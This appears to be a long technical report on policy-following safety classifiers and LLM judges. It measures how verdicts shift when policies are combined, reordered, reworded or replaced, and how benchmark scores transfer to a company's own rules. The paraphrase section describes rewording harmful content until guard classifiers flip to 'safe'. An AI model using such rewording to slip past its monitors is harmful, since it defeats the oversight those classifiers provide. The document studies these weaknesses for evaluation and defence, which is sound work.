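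Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, changed only the order of the rules in the prompt. The accuracy of DynaGuard-8B, a classifier trained to apply user-written rules, fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while GuardReasoner-3B's rose from 60.7% to 67.1%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored about 77% with either order, even though about 11% of its verdicts changed when the order did.

The most careful measurements are of language models that grade chatbot answers against a checklist, a task much like applying several policies. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a model's verdict on a criterion presented alone with its verdict on the same criterion in a full list. On medical conversations with up to ten criteria each, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of the criteria, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of the conversations.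 Random variation can't explain this, since every model gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers ran it again.

Interference also grew as the list got longer. On research questions scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's scores changed by an average of 0.20 with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. Even adding criteria from unrelated conversations changed the results, and only 20% of Qwen3-32B's answers kept all their scores.

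But a changed verdict isn't necessarily a worse one. On the medical conversations, Qwen3-32B agreed with the reference model, GPT-4.1, on 83.0% of criteria when judging them separately and 81.5% when judging them together. Qwen3-8B's agreement rose from 72.9% to 77.3%. This is only a rough check because GPT-4.1 can also be wrong, but it fits with GPT-5.5's better results when it was given all the rules at once.

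One likely cause is that a language model writes its verdicts in sequence, so each verdict can influence the next. In the rubric study, one model's analysis of the second criterion drew noticeably on its analysis of the first. *Multi-Crit* (2025) reports that GPT-4o did worse on every metric when it judged several criteria in one pass, despite instructions to treat each one separately. People have a similar weakness, the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises their ratings of others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites this effect as a reason to judge criteria one at a time.

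Google blamed the length of the prompt, but more text isn't always harmful. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) finds that accuracy rises on average as the policy text becomes more detailed. In *PL-Guard* (2026), which applies policies as logical rules, a detailed policy gave better results than a moderately detailed one, but a very detailed policy brought no further gain. In both cases, the extra text explains a policy that the classifier needs. These results don't show that adding seven other policies is safe, because most of them are irrelevant to any given message.

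### Policies with up to 100 rules

Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard, a family of classifiers for agent records, on policies with between 1 and 100 rules. Their 8-billion-parameter model has an accuracy of 89.5% on the whole test set and 88.4% on policies with 51 to 100 rules. Its exact-match accuracy is 77.1% overall and 77.2% on the longest policies.

These figures suggest that a classifier with the right training can handle long policies, but they don't measure the effect of adding rules. Feng and colleagues warn that the length groups differ in content and in the mix of labels. The longest policies may have come with easier records.

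The independence formula would be misleading here. Under that formula, an exact match of 77% with 75 rules would require an accuracy of about 99.7% on each rule. That figure would overstate how hard the task is, because most rules in a long list have nothing to do with the record and are presumably easy to rule out. Feng and colleagues lengthened some policies by adding rules that the agent hadn't broken.

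Half of the test records break no rule, which also raises the exact-match score because an empty list is the right answer for them. AdaGuard's published precision and recall imply that it correctly cleared 484 of the 500 compliant records. That leaves 287 exact matches among the 500 violating records, or 57%. For a company that wants to know which policy a harmful message broke, this figure is more relevant than the overall 77%.

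The 8-billion-parameter model's exact match also falls to 70.7% on DynaBench, which tests new kinds of rules. Each evaluation was run only once.

### One call for each policy or one for all

If the company uses a separate call for each policy, in the same form the developer tested, both setups have one policy per prompt, so the developer's recall for each policy can carry over under the same conditions as before. Putting all eight policies in one prompt requires a new test, because interference depends on the model and can go in either direction.

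Separate calls cost more, but how much more depends on the length of the content. Suppose each policy is 500 tokens long:

| Content to check | Input tokens, eight calls | Input tokens, one call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short message, 50 tokens | 4,400 | 4,050 |
| Long conversation, 3,000 tokens | 28,000 | 7,000 |

For a short message, one call and eight calls require about the same amount of reading, because nearly all the input is policy text. For a long conversation, the classifier has to read the whole conversation again in each of the eight calls. Some servers can store the computation for text that opens every prompt, such as a fixed policy, which lowers the computation for a single call relative to eight. A classifier that reasons before it answers also has to write out its reasoning in every call.

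Separate calls can be as fast as a single call if the company has enough hardware to run them at the same time. If it runs them in sequence, the delays add up, though the choice of model can affect the total time more than the number of calls does. In Li and colleagues' tests on lists averaging about 14 rules, Qwen3-4B took 0.23 seconds per item and its reasoning version took 7.0 seconds. Fourteen sequential calls to Qwen3-4B would take about 3.2 seconds, less than half as long as one call to the reasoning version.

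Policies that refer to each other are harder to split into separate prompts. OpenAI's guide advises stating which policy takes priority in a conflict, but a classifier given one policy at a time can't apply that instruction. The company would have to copy the relevant exceptions into each prompt or resolve conflicts in its own software.

A company can also group related policies. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) sorts nine labels into sexual, graphic and hostile content and makes three calls per post, because ten examples for each label wouldn't all fit in one prompt. Grouping reduces the number of policies that can interfere with each other, but it puts the most similar ones together, and those may be the easiest to confuse.

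Another option is a classifier built to produce many labels at once. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 0.3 billion parameters that scores 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies in one pass, rather than writing its answers in sequence. It handles up to 16 times as many inputs per second as larger guard models. Its average F1 on prompts is 87.7%, compared with 89.4% for the best model in the comparison. The labels can still affect each other, because the model processes all of them together with the text. Zaratiana and colleagues left the jailbreak labels out of the final verdict because average F1 was highest without them. GLiGuard works with a set of supported labels, so it isn't a direct substitute for a classifier that reads a company's own policies.

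### An experiment to isolate interference

Researchers could measure interference by scoring only the verdicts on one target policy. They would run the classifier on a fixed set of messages with that policy alone, then with one, three and seven others in the prompt. They would keep the model, template, threshold and reasoning effort the same, and also the wording of every policy, because rewording alone can change verdicts. Scoring a single policy removes the effects of stricter scoring and accumulated false alarms, so any systematic change comes from the added policies.

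The test needs both violating and harmless messages, correctly labeled for the target policy, so that the researchers can tell whether a changed verdict is an error or a correction. Suppose that, among 1,000 violating messages, adding seven policies to the prompt turns 50 correct verdicts wrong and 20 wrong verdicts correct. Recall falls by 3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 points. Testing the two prompts on different messages would give a margin of about 2.8 points, almost as large as the drop.

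Several controls would help to explain a change:

- **Repeat runs.** Running the target policy alone twice shows how many verdicts change by chance.
- **Order.** The target policy should appear first, last and in the middle, with the other policies in random order.
- **Filler text.** Replacing the other policies with irrelevant text of the same length shows whether length alone is the problem.
- **Similar and unrelated policies.** A harassment policy may interfere with a hate speech policy more than one about refunds does.
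- **Number of verdicts.** Asking for a verdict on only the target policy, with all eight in the prompt, separates the effect of reading other policies from the effect of writing other verdicts.

For classifiers that produce a score, the researchers should also compare AUC. If a longer prompt only raises every score, a new threshold could correct the shift, but it could not correct a drop in AUC. A classifier that mostly ignores its policies would show little interference, so the researchers should first check that its verdicts depend on the target policy.

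A developer that already has an exact-match score for a prompt with several policies could measure the effect of combining them by running the same test with one call per policy. Suppose separate calls average 93% accuracy on each policy and 58% on exact match, while the combined prompt gets 46% on exact match. The drop from 93% to 58% comes from exact-match scoring, and the further 12 points come from putting the policies in one prompt. For gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI has published only the third figure, the exact-match accuracy with the combined prompt.

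## How much do verdicts change when the same policy or content is reworded?

The company behind the support assistant will write its eight policies in its own words, and its customers will phrase the same request in many ways. To measure how rewording affects verdicts, researchers reword the policy or content without changing its meaning, run the classifier again and count verdict flips. A verdict flip is a different verdict on the same content after a change that should not matter.

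The wording can change in the template (the instructions around the policy), the policy text, the output format or the content being checked. The first three are part of the configuration, so an operator can copy them from the developer's test, but nobody controls how customers word the content.

Flip counts need a baseline, because many language models don't give the same answer twice. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested models that judge an AI agent's next step. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spacing in the user's request changed. Careful studies therefore report

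excess flip rate = flip rate after rewording − flip rate without rewording.

### Twelve prompts for one judge

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, varied the judge's prompt template. In every test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model, classified six chat models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench as harmful or not. Zhang wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm. They asked for either a claim-by-claim or an overall assessment, and either gave the judge the role of an expert or only stated the task. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

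The judge labeled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, depending on the prompt. Small changes in wording produced much of this range. The rate was 20.3% with the instruction "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% with "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric".

Across the six chat models, the gap between the highest and lowest rate among the 12 prompts averaged 13.4 points. In the combination with the widest gap for each model, the three wordings alone differed by an average of 10.8 points. Structure mattered less. The rate averaged 13.6% for overall assessment and 10.7% for claim-by-claim assessment, and dropping the expert role raised it from 11.4% to 12.9%. These averages support Zhang's conclusion that surface wording is the main source of variation. However, the difference between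 13.4 and 10.8 doesn't measure the effect of structure, because 12 prompts will nearly always span a wider range than three.

For DeepSeek V3, the third wording was the strictest in all four combinations, for no obvious reason in the system prompts that Zhang prints. The cause may be in the rest of the prompt, which the paper describes but doesn't print. This pattern also makes a second experiment harder to interpret, in which Zhang divided the prompts among three judge models. GLM-5 gave the highest average rate, 14.2%, but it had received all the third wordings. Sonnet's average on those four prompts was about 17%, so GLM-5 may be more lenient than Sonnet.

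Averaged over the six chat models, the harmful-response rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6% across prompts, and most of that variation came from requests for copyrighted text. These requests are a quarter of the test, and their rate varied by 39.6 points, enough to move the overall rate by about 10 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful is debatable, and a company whose policies cover only threats and fraud might see much smaller changes. The harassment rate didn't change, but only because the judge found no harmful responses in that category with any prompt.

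Zhang had no human labels, so the study shows that the prompts disagree without showing which one is right.

### Equivalent policies

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, changed the policy text. They propose three principles:

- If a rewrite keeps the policy's meaning, verdicts should stay the same.
- If the policy becomes more lenient, verdicts should change in that direction.
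- Any remaining flips should fall mainly on cases about which people also disagree.

The second principle is there because a judge that ignored the policy would satisfy the first one perfectly.

The judges were again general models, which read agent records from two public datasets and applied a policy with six rules. A language model rewrote the policy, and three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the same force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default verdict and threshold. For example, rewrites of the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization" changed its sentence structure, swapped in synonyms, or moved the exception to the front. Weng and colleagues also ran the original prompt three times to measure how often verdicts changed without any rewording.

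| Judge | Verdicts that differ between reruns | Excess flips: sentence structure | Excess flips: synonyms | Excess flips: exception moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% |

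The paper gives 9.1% as the maximum, although its results include 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model, had no excess flips. The negative numbers may be partly an artefact of how Weng and colleagues subtract rerun noise. They seem to compare each rewrite with the majority verdict of three runs, but measure rerun noise between single runs, which vary more than a majority verdict. Subtracting that noise would then remove slightly too much for noisy judges.

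It is also hard to confirm that a rewrite keeps the original meaning. One printed rewrite replaces "authorization" with "consent", but a manager can authorize a disclosure that the customer never consented to. Even so, replacing words with synonyms caused the fewest excess verdict flips for every judge.

Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and 515 of the 516 flips went from unsafe to safe. The judges' verdicts therefore depend on what the policy means. This switch flipped several times as many verdicts as meaningless changes did, so the results don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength".

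On the third principle, they report that 18% to 43% of all flips after an equivalent rewrite were on clear cases. Because this is a share of flips, it doesn't measure how often clear cases flip, and it includes flips that a rerun would have caused anyway. The more informative excess flip rates for GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek were 2.7% to 3.7% on clear cases and 3.3% to 4.0% on ambiguous ones, so these models are sensitive to wording even on clear cases.

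The paper combines the three principles in a Policy Invariance Score:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess flip rate + 0.3 × share of strict-to-lenient flips in the wrong direction + 0.3 × share of flips that are on clear cases after an equivalent rewrite)

Negative values count as 0. GPT-5.6-sol scores lower than GPT-5.4-mini (0.54 versus 0.70), even though only GPT-5.4-mini has any excess flips. The last term in the formula causes this. For example, a judge that flipped one verdict in 10,000 would score 0 if that flip was on a clear case.

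Weng and colleagues also added irrelevant metadata to the policy, such as a version number and a review date. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 10.5% for GPT-5.4-mini. These rates don't seem to subtract the changes that happen on a rerun, which affect 6.8% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts. The direction of the flips is better evidence of a real effect, since 35 of the 43 went from safe to unsafe. If new metadata flipped 3.5% of the support assistant's harmless messages to unsafe, it would add about 35,000 false alarms a day to the existing 30,000.

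The judges mostly flipped on different items. For any two of the four smaller judges, less than 20% of the items that flipped for at least one of them flipped for both. If two judges each flipped on a random 20% of items, that figure would be about 11%, so the observed overlap is roughly what chance would produce. An operator therefore can't use the items that flip for one judge to find those that flip for another. A judge's flip rate with one policy is also a poor guide to its rate with another. Among the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess flip rate with the first policy and the highest with a second one.

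The output format clearly matters, though neither Zhang nor Weng and colleagues tested it on its own. Weng and colleagues asked for verdicts in JSON, a text format that software can read, and Gemini 3 Flash often returned malformed JSON. Its excess flip rate across all the equivalent rewrites is 7.6% without those replies and 26.6% if each counts as a flip. How an operator handles unreadable replies could therefore matter more than the wording of the policy.

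### More detailed policies

A longer policy usually says something different, so a verdict that changes between a short and a detailed version isn't necessarily a failure. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compared short and detailed policies on posts from the social network Bluesky, mostly using general models that read text and images. The researchers started with one-sentence descriptions of each label, then added the platform's principles and detailed rules. On randomly chosen posts, the extra detail roughly halved the share that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The detailed rules contain exceptions that the short version lacks. For example, crude language doesn't count as "rude" unless it attacks a person or group.

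Two of the models gave the same verdict at every level of detail for 95% and 96% of the posts. Their verdicts changed on the other 5% and 4%, a larger share than the 2.7% of posts in which human annotators found violations.

The study also includes a dedicated classifier, Llama Guard 4. Replacing its built-in categories with Bluesky's policy reduced the share of random posts it flagged from 11.5% to 7.5% and raised its F1 from 0.14 to 0.24. The general model that Meta built Llama Guard 4 from had an F1 of 0.44 with the Bluesky policy.

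Google repeats its warning about sensitivity to policy wording in the model card for ShieldGemma 2, a dedicated image classifier, but doesn't quantify that sensitivity. Some of it is deliberate, because the recommended prompt tells the model to follow the policy's exact language and add no interpretation, so an operator who shortens "gratuitous violence" to "violence" changes the rule. The F1 scores on the card, from 85.0% to 93.7%, are for Google's own three policy texts.

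### Paraphrased content

The best evidence on dedicated classifiers comes from tests that reword the content. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma in two sizes each. A small language model paraphrased chatbot responses and discarded any paraphrase it judged to have a different meaning. A response counted as flipped if at least one paraphrase got the opposite label.

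The verdict flipped for fewer than 1% of the responses that a classifier had confidently scored as safe. Among those it had confidently scored as unsafe, the verdict flipped for 36% to 75%, depending on the classifier. There are several reasons to discount the second result, which would otherwise be alarming because these are the responses a classifier is supposed to stop.

If a response counts as flipped when any of its paraphrases changes the verdict, the flip rate grows with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase has a 10% chance of flipping the verdict, ten independent paraphrases will flip about 65% of responses. This rate reasonably measures what happens when someone keeps rewording a message until it gets through, but it far overstates how often verdicts flip in ordinary traffic. The unsafe group was probably also small, judging by rates such as exactly 50%, 60% and 75%.

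Some of the paraphrases also change the meaning. One turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which raised Llama Guard's safety score from 0.21 to 0.90. When Pinneri and Louizos checked their filter on sentence pairs with human ratings, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. A stricter setting raised this to 92% but rejected nearly all the genuine paraphrases.

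Pinneri and Louizos then trained the classifiers to be more consistent, without human labels. Their method computes one target score for each set of paraphrases and trains the model to move every paraphrase's score toward it. Using the average as the target made the classifiers lean toward "safe" and lowered their accuracy, so the researchers chose a more cautious target. This is the 25th percentile of the scores if a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the 75th if a few score much less safe, and about the 40th otherwise.

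This training reduced the average flip rate by about 58%. That average weights the safe, ambiguous and unsafe groups equally, however many responses each contains, so the share of all responses that flip may have fallen by a different amount. Accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Both ShieldGemma models became more consistent, but their accuracy was still below 50% after training.

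The gains carried over only partly to styles that weren't in the training data, such as legal language and pirate talk. All six classifiers changed their verdicts on fewer of the responses they had scored as unsafe. But three of them changed their verdicts on more of the responses they had scored as safe. For the larger Granite Guardian, one of those three, the share of safe verdicts that changed rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

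Demirkiran and Ernstberger found much smaller effects when they reworded the user's request to an agent in six ways. No general model's flip rate was more than 1.4 points above its rate for the spacing change. For the four classifiers built to judge agents, the increase was 1.3 points for Safiron, 1.4 for TS-Guard, 1.8 for AgentDoG and 3.5 for ShieldAgent. Translating the request had a larger effect than rewording it in English.

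One likely reason for the small effects is that these classifiers read more than the request. The agent's actions stayed the same, and in about 60% of the steps the record already contained most of the request's content. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a verdict after rewording, but it also gave identical verdicts when the researchers removed the request. Its stability therefore doesn't show that it would interpret a reworded request correctly if the verdict depended on the request.

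### Flips that cancel out

Two prompts can have the same accuracy and still disagree about many items. Suppose the company tests two wordings of a policy on 1,000 messages:

| | Second wording right | Second wording wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First wording right | 850 | 50 |
| First wording wrong | 50 | 50 |

Both wordings are 90% accurate, but 100 verdicts flipped between them. Each flip makes a right verdict wrong or a wrong one right, so the flip rate is at least the difference between the two accuracies and at most the sum of the two error rates. For two prompts that are each 90% accurate, it can be anywhere from 0% to 20%. When Li and colleagues reordered the rules, for example, many of one model's verdicts changed but its accuracy barely did.

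An average score can also hide large changes on individual prompts. Pinneri and Louizos wrote polite refusals by hand and attached them to many prompts. Llama Guard gave the refusal "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" an average safety score of 0.976, but on at least one prompt the score for that refusal differed by 0.988 from the score for a standard refusal.

When rewording flips as many verdicts from block to allow as from allow to block, whether this matters depends on how the company uses the verdicts. If the flips balance within harmful messages and within harmless ones, reviewers will have the same amount of work, but a customer whose message is blocked under one wording and allowed under the other may still complain.

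It is worse when the flips cancel only because of the mix of messages in the test. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 messages are harmful. With the second wording, the classifier catches 50 more of them but also flags 50 more harmless messages, so accuracy stays at 90% while recall and the false positive rate both rise by 10 points. On the support assistant's traffic, the classifier would catch 100 more violations and raise 99,900 more false alarms each day.

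### One prompt or several

A score measured with one prompt is evidence of how the classifier performs with that prompt, so a company that writes its own policy needs to test the classifier with that policy's text.

The margin of error usually reported with a score doesn't account for this difference between prompts. For DeepSeek V3, the average rate over Zhang's 12 prompts was about 26%. With 400 items, the margin of error from sampling alone is 4.3 points either way for a rate like that. The standard deviation between prompts was 8.8 points, so a confidence interval from one prompt would often exclude the result from another.

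Suppose a developer reports recall of 84%, 90% and 93% for three equivalent wordings. These figures are a better guide than the 90% alone, but recall for a fourth wording could still fall outside that range. A developer who tries more prompts will usually find a wider range, and the developer's prompts aren't a random sample of what operators write. The range also depends on how different the prompts are. The share of injections detected ranged from 11% to 93% across Fomin's four judge prompts, which differed in content as well as phrasing.

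Reports of recall for each prompt should include the false positive rate for the same prompt, because a wording that raises both may only have the same effect as lowering the threshold. An operator who picks the best of several prompts has to test it again on new items, because its score on the original items is probably too high.

A narrow range is a good sign only if the classifier's verdicts depend on the policy. The developer can check this by adding a strict and a lenient version of the policy to the test and seeing whether the classifier flags more content under the strict version and less under the lenient one.

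## Does a score survive a change in what counts as a violation?

Unlike rewording a policy, adopting a different rule changes the right answer for some messages. A score based on the developer's labels then no longer measures how well the classifier applies the company's rule.

A message can violate one reasonable policy but not another. Suppose a customer writes, "The courier who left my parcel in the rain is an idiot." This violates the developer's harassment policy, which forbids insults aimed at any real person. The company's policy forbids threats and slurs but allows rude complaints, because people who contact a support desk are often angry.

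Suppose 200 of the developer's 1,000 harmful prompts are insults of this kind, and the classifier flagged 190 of them. The company's rule counts them as harmless, so recall is 710/800, or about 89%, close to the original 90%. The false positive rate rises from 3% to (30 + 190)/1,200, or 18.3%, even though the classifier's verdicts are the same. This calculation requires the verdicts on the insults as well as the published 90% and 3%.

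### Benchmarks that draw the line in different places

Existing benchmarks already apply different rules. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) complains that guard models and safety datasets follow divergent policies, and its own results are a good illustration. It scores the classifier in a strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. These are F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

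| Prompt benchmark | Strict | Loose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ToxicChat | 68.9% | 82.8% |
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Aegis | 91.4% | 76.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1% | 82.5% |

The benchmark labels are the same in both columns. Strict mode fits Aegis and loose mode fits ToxicChat, so ToxicChat's labellers probably allowed a lot of borderline content that would be labelled unsafe in Aegis.

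The report's headline average of 90.0% over seven prompt benchmarks uses whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark. With one mode throughout, the average would be about 86%, below the 87.0% of a rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. A company with one policy has to pick one mode, so the 86% average is more relevant to it.

Annotators who apply the same rule can also disagree. If two annotators disagree on 5% of items, a classifier's accuracy can differ by up to 5 points depending on whose labels are used. Recall can change much more when violations are rare. Suppose two people each label 20 of 1,000 messages as violations but agree on only 10 of them. A classifier that flags exactly the first person's 20 has 100% recall by that person's labels and 50% by the second person's, while its accuracy falls only from 100% to 98%.

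*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani et al., 2025) reports that human reviewers agreed with 92.6% of the labels on 743 training examples from DynaBench, its dataset of custom rules. That is a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper compares this with a kappa of 0.72 for WildGuard's data and concludes that its own labels are reliable. The comparison is weak because the WildGuard figure is a different kappa statistic and concerns whether a response is a refusal. For the test set, which matters more here, reviewers checked only 25 examples and agreed with 24 of the labels, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be as low as 80%.

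### DynaBench and rules outside the usual harm lists

DynaBench tests rules that a general harm list would not include, such as "Do not give discounts" or a 60-day limit on returns. Hoover and colleagues mention a case in which Air Canada was held liable for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake, the kind of failure a support desk might worry about.

The test set has 543 conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each comes with a policy of 13.8 rules on average, and the classifier has to decide whether the chatbot broke any of them. The researchers described each interaction by hand, including how the chatbot breaks or follows the policy, and language models helped write the dialogue. No rule appears in both the training and test sets. Some cases deliberately reverse the usual answer. For example, a medical policy allows anatomical terms.

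| Classifier | Average F1 on six safety benchmarks | F1 on DynaBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.9% | 70.1% |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 81.5% | 22.0% |
| WildGuard | 80.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 72.1% | 13.1% |

The safety average is almost useless for predicting the DynaBench score. GuardReasoner has the highest average in the table but scores 51 points below DynaGuard on the custom rules. DynaGuard's own score is less impressive than it looks, because violations make up 267 of the 543 conversations and flagging everything would give an F1 of about 66%.

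Feng and colleagues ran two Qwen3Guard models on the same test, and the models detected five and six of the 267 violations (recall of 1.87% and 2.25%). They put the policy in the prompt, but Qwen3Guard still applied its built-in list of harms, which doesn't cover discounts. The low recall reflects the mismatch between the policy and that list, and isn't evidence that Qwen3Guard is bad at finding the harms on its list. A deployer could miss this mismatch because the classifier accepts the policy text and returns normal-looking verdicts.

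The drop is much smaller when the new rules are closer to the old ones. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, compared Aegis 2.0, whose harm categories are familiar to most guard models, with a set of financial-services risks such as misconduct. F1 partly reflects prevalence, which seems to differ between the two datasets, so recall is the better comparison:

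| Model | Recall, familiar categories | Recall, financial risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66% | 55% |
| The general model it was built from | 90% | 83% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 81% | 63% |
| The general model it was built from | 90% | 79% |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 90% | 74% |
| The general model it was built from | 82% | 80% |

The general models also lost recall, but less than the guard models did. In all three of these pairs, the general model had a higher F1 on the financial risks. Liu and colleagues say this is consistent across models, but the smallest Llama Guard had a higher F1 than its base model, 0.58 to 0.54.

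### The same image under different rules

Two image benchmarks separate the effect of new rules from that of new content by keeping the image and changing only the rules.

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built PolicyShiftBench from 265 images and 28 policies. They had three models record facts about each image, such as whether it shows nudity or a medical setting, and took the majority answer. Fixed rules then turned these facts into a label for each policy. For example, a nude in a classical painting passes the social-media policy, which has an exception for art, but fails the family policy, which doesn't. All but three of the images pass at least one policy and fail at least one other.

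The benchmark's paired score looks at two prompts with the same image and opposite correct answers, and gives credit only if the model gets both right. A model that ignores the policy scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores about 25. These are some of the results, averaged over familiar and held-out policies:

| Model | F1 | Paired score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |
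| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 9.1 | 0.0 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but its paired score is far below what random guessing would get. The correct answer is "block" half the time, so a model that blocked every image would get an F1 of 66.7 and a paired score of 0. People who took the test answered 89% of it correctly, so some of the models' errors may come from ambiguous images or wrong labels.

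*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeEditBench, a benchmark of about 60 pairs of images. One image in each pair is unsafe by ordinary standards, and the other is an edited copy with the problem removed, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators labelled every image under five policies. They labelled none of the images unsafe under the most permissive policy and 59% unsafe under the strictest, which forbids even a couple's embrace.

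The overall score averages F1 across the policies, with accuracy in place of F1 for the most permissive one. The best classifier, a version of the researchers' own SafeGuard-VL, scored 49.4. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model it was built from, scored 48.7, so the extra training added less than a point. QwenGuard-3B came last with 5.2. A classifier that never flagged anything would score about 20, since it would score 100 under the permissive policy and zero under the other four.

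Piao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. After training on the permissive policy, it called everything safe. Every training label under that policy was "safe", so the model had nothing else to learn, though they present the result as a failure to generalise. After training on the strictest policy, its scores on the two most permissive policies fell only from 47.5 to 40.7 and from 20.6 to 19.2 in their table, though they describe these drops as severe. Its scores on the two mainstream policies rose slightly.

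### Recognising risk without applying the rule

The usual explanation for these failures is that a classifier that always sees the same policy in training can learn which content is generally risky and ignore the policy text. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model from Ant Group, argues that this is why putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee a new verdict.

Li and colleagues tested this more directly by taking conversations that violate a policy and deleting only the violated rule, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B's verdict changed to safe in 36% of cases, compared with 64% for the general model Qwen3-4B and 82% for its reasoning version. If the company dropped a rule, DynaGuard might keep enforcing it much of the time.

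The comparison between models is rough. Qwen3-4B had an F1 of only 27% with the full policies, which means it missed most violations. Its 64% is therefore probably based on far fewer cases than DynaGuard's 36%. Some conversations may also break one of the remaining rules, so "unsafe" would still be correct for them.

The same experiment provides evidence against the simplest version of the shortcut, in which a classifier reacts only to risky content. When Li and colleagues deleted the whole policy, all three models called almost everything safe, so their F1 scores fell below 6%. A classifier using that shortcut would have kept flagging the risky content. DynaGuard may instead have learned what a rule-breaking conversation looks like, and may look for one whenever the prompt contains some rules.

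The image results also have more than one explanation. GuardReasoner-VL-3B and Llama Guard 4 both have paired scores near zero, but only GuardReasoner-VL-3B's results closely fit the suspected shortcut based on risky content. Its accuracy and F1 on the familiar policies imply that it blocked about 84% of the cases it should have blocked and 79% of those it should have passed. The same calculation for Llama Guard 4 gives about 20% and 16%, so it mostly let images through, whatever the policy.

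There is strong evidence that many specialised classifiers underuse the policy, but weaker evidence for why. Not all models have this problem. When Weng and colleagues switched general models from a strict policy to a lenient one, almost all the verdicts that changed moved in the right direction.

### Training on varied policies

If fixed policies cause the problem, training on many different policies should reduce it. The cleanest test is in Hoover and colleagues' paper, where they trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on different data with the same number of examples:

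| Training data | F1 on WildGuard | F1 on DynaBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 41.0% | 26.7% |
| Ordinary safety datasets | 79.6% | 33.3% |
| DynaBench's varied policies | 68.0% | 75.4% |

Training on the varied policies raised the DynaBench score by 42 points compared with training on ordinary safety data, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. It also lowered the score on WildGuard's conventional harms by about 12 points.

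Feng and colleagues built AdaGuard from Qwen3Guard's weights. After training on varied policies for agent records, the 8-billion-parameter model's recall on DynaBench rose from 2.25% to 74.9%, and its false positive rate rose from zero to about 21%.

Other training methods edit the policy and update the label to match. Liu and colleagues deleted harm categories or rewrote their definitions. On the financial risks, this raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's F1 to 0.83, from 0.71 with ordinary fine-tuning. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.80, but the model had scored 0.81 before any fine-tuning, so the method only recovered most of what ordinary fine-tuning had lost. Their edits can turn an allowed message into a violation but never the reverse, so a company whose policy is more lenient than usual, like the support desk that tolerates insults, may benefit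 less.

*SingGuard*'s training data includes rule changes in both directions. The model is 74.2% accurate when the rules change, compared with 64.7% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. That comparison covers the whole training process, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the edited rules.

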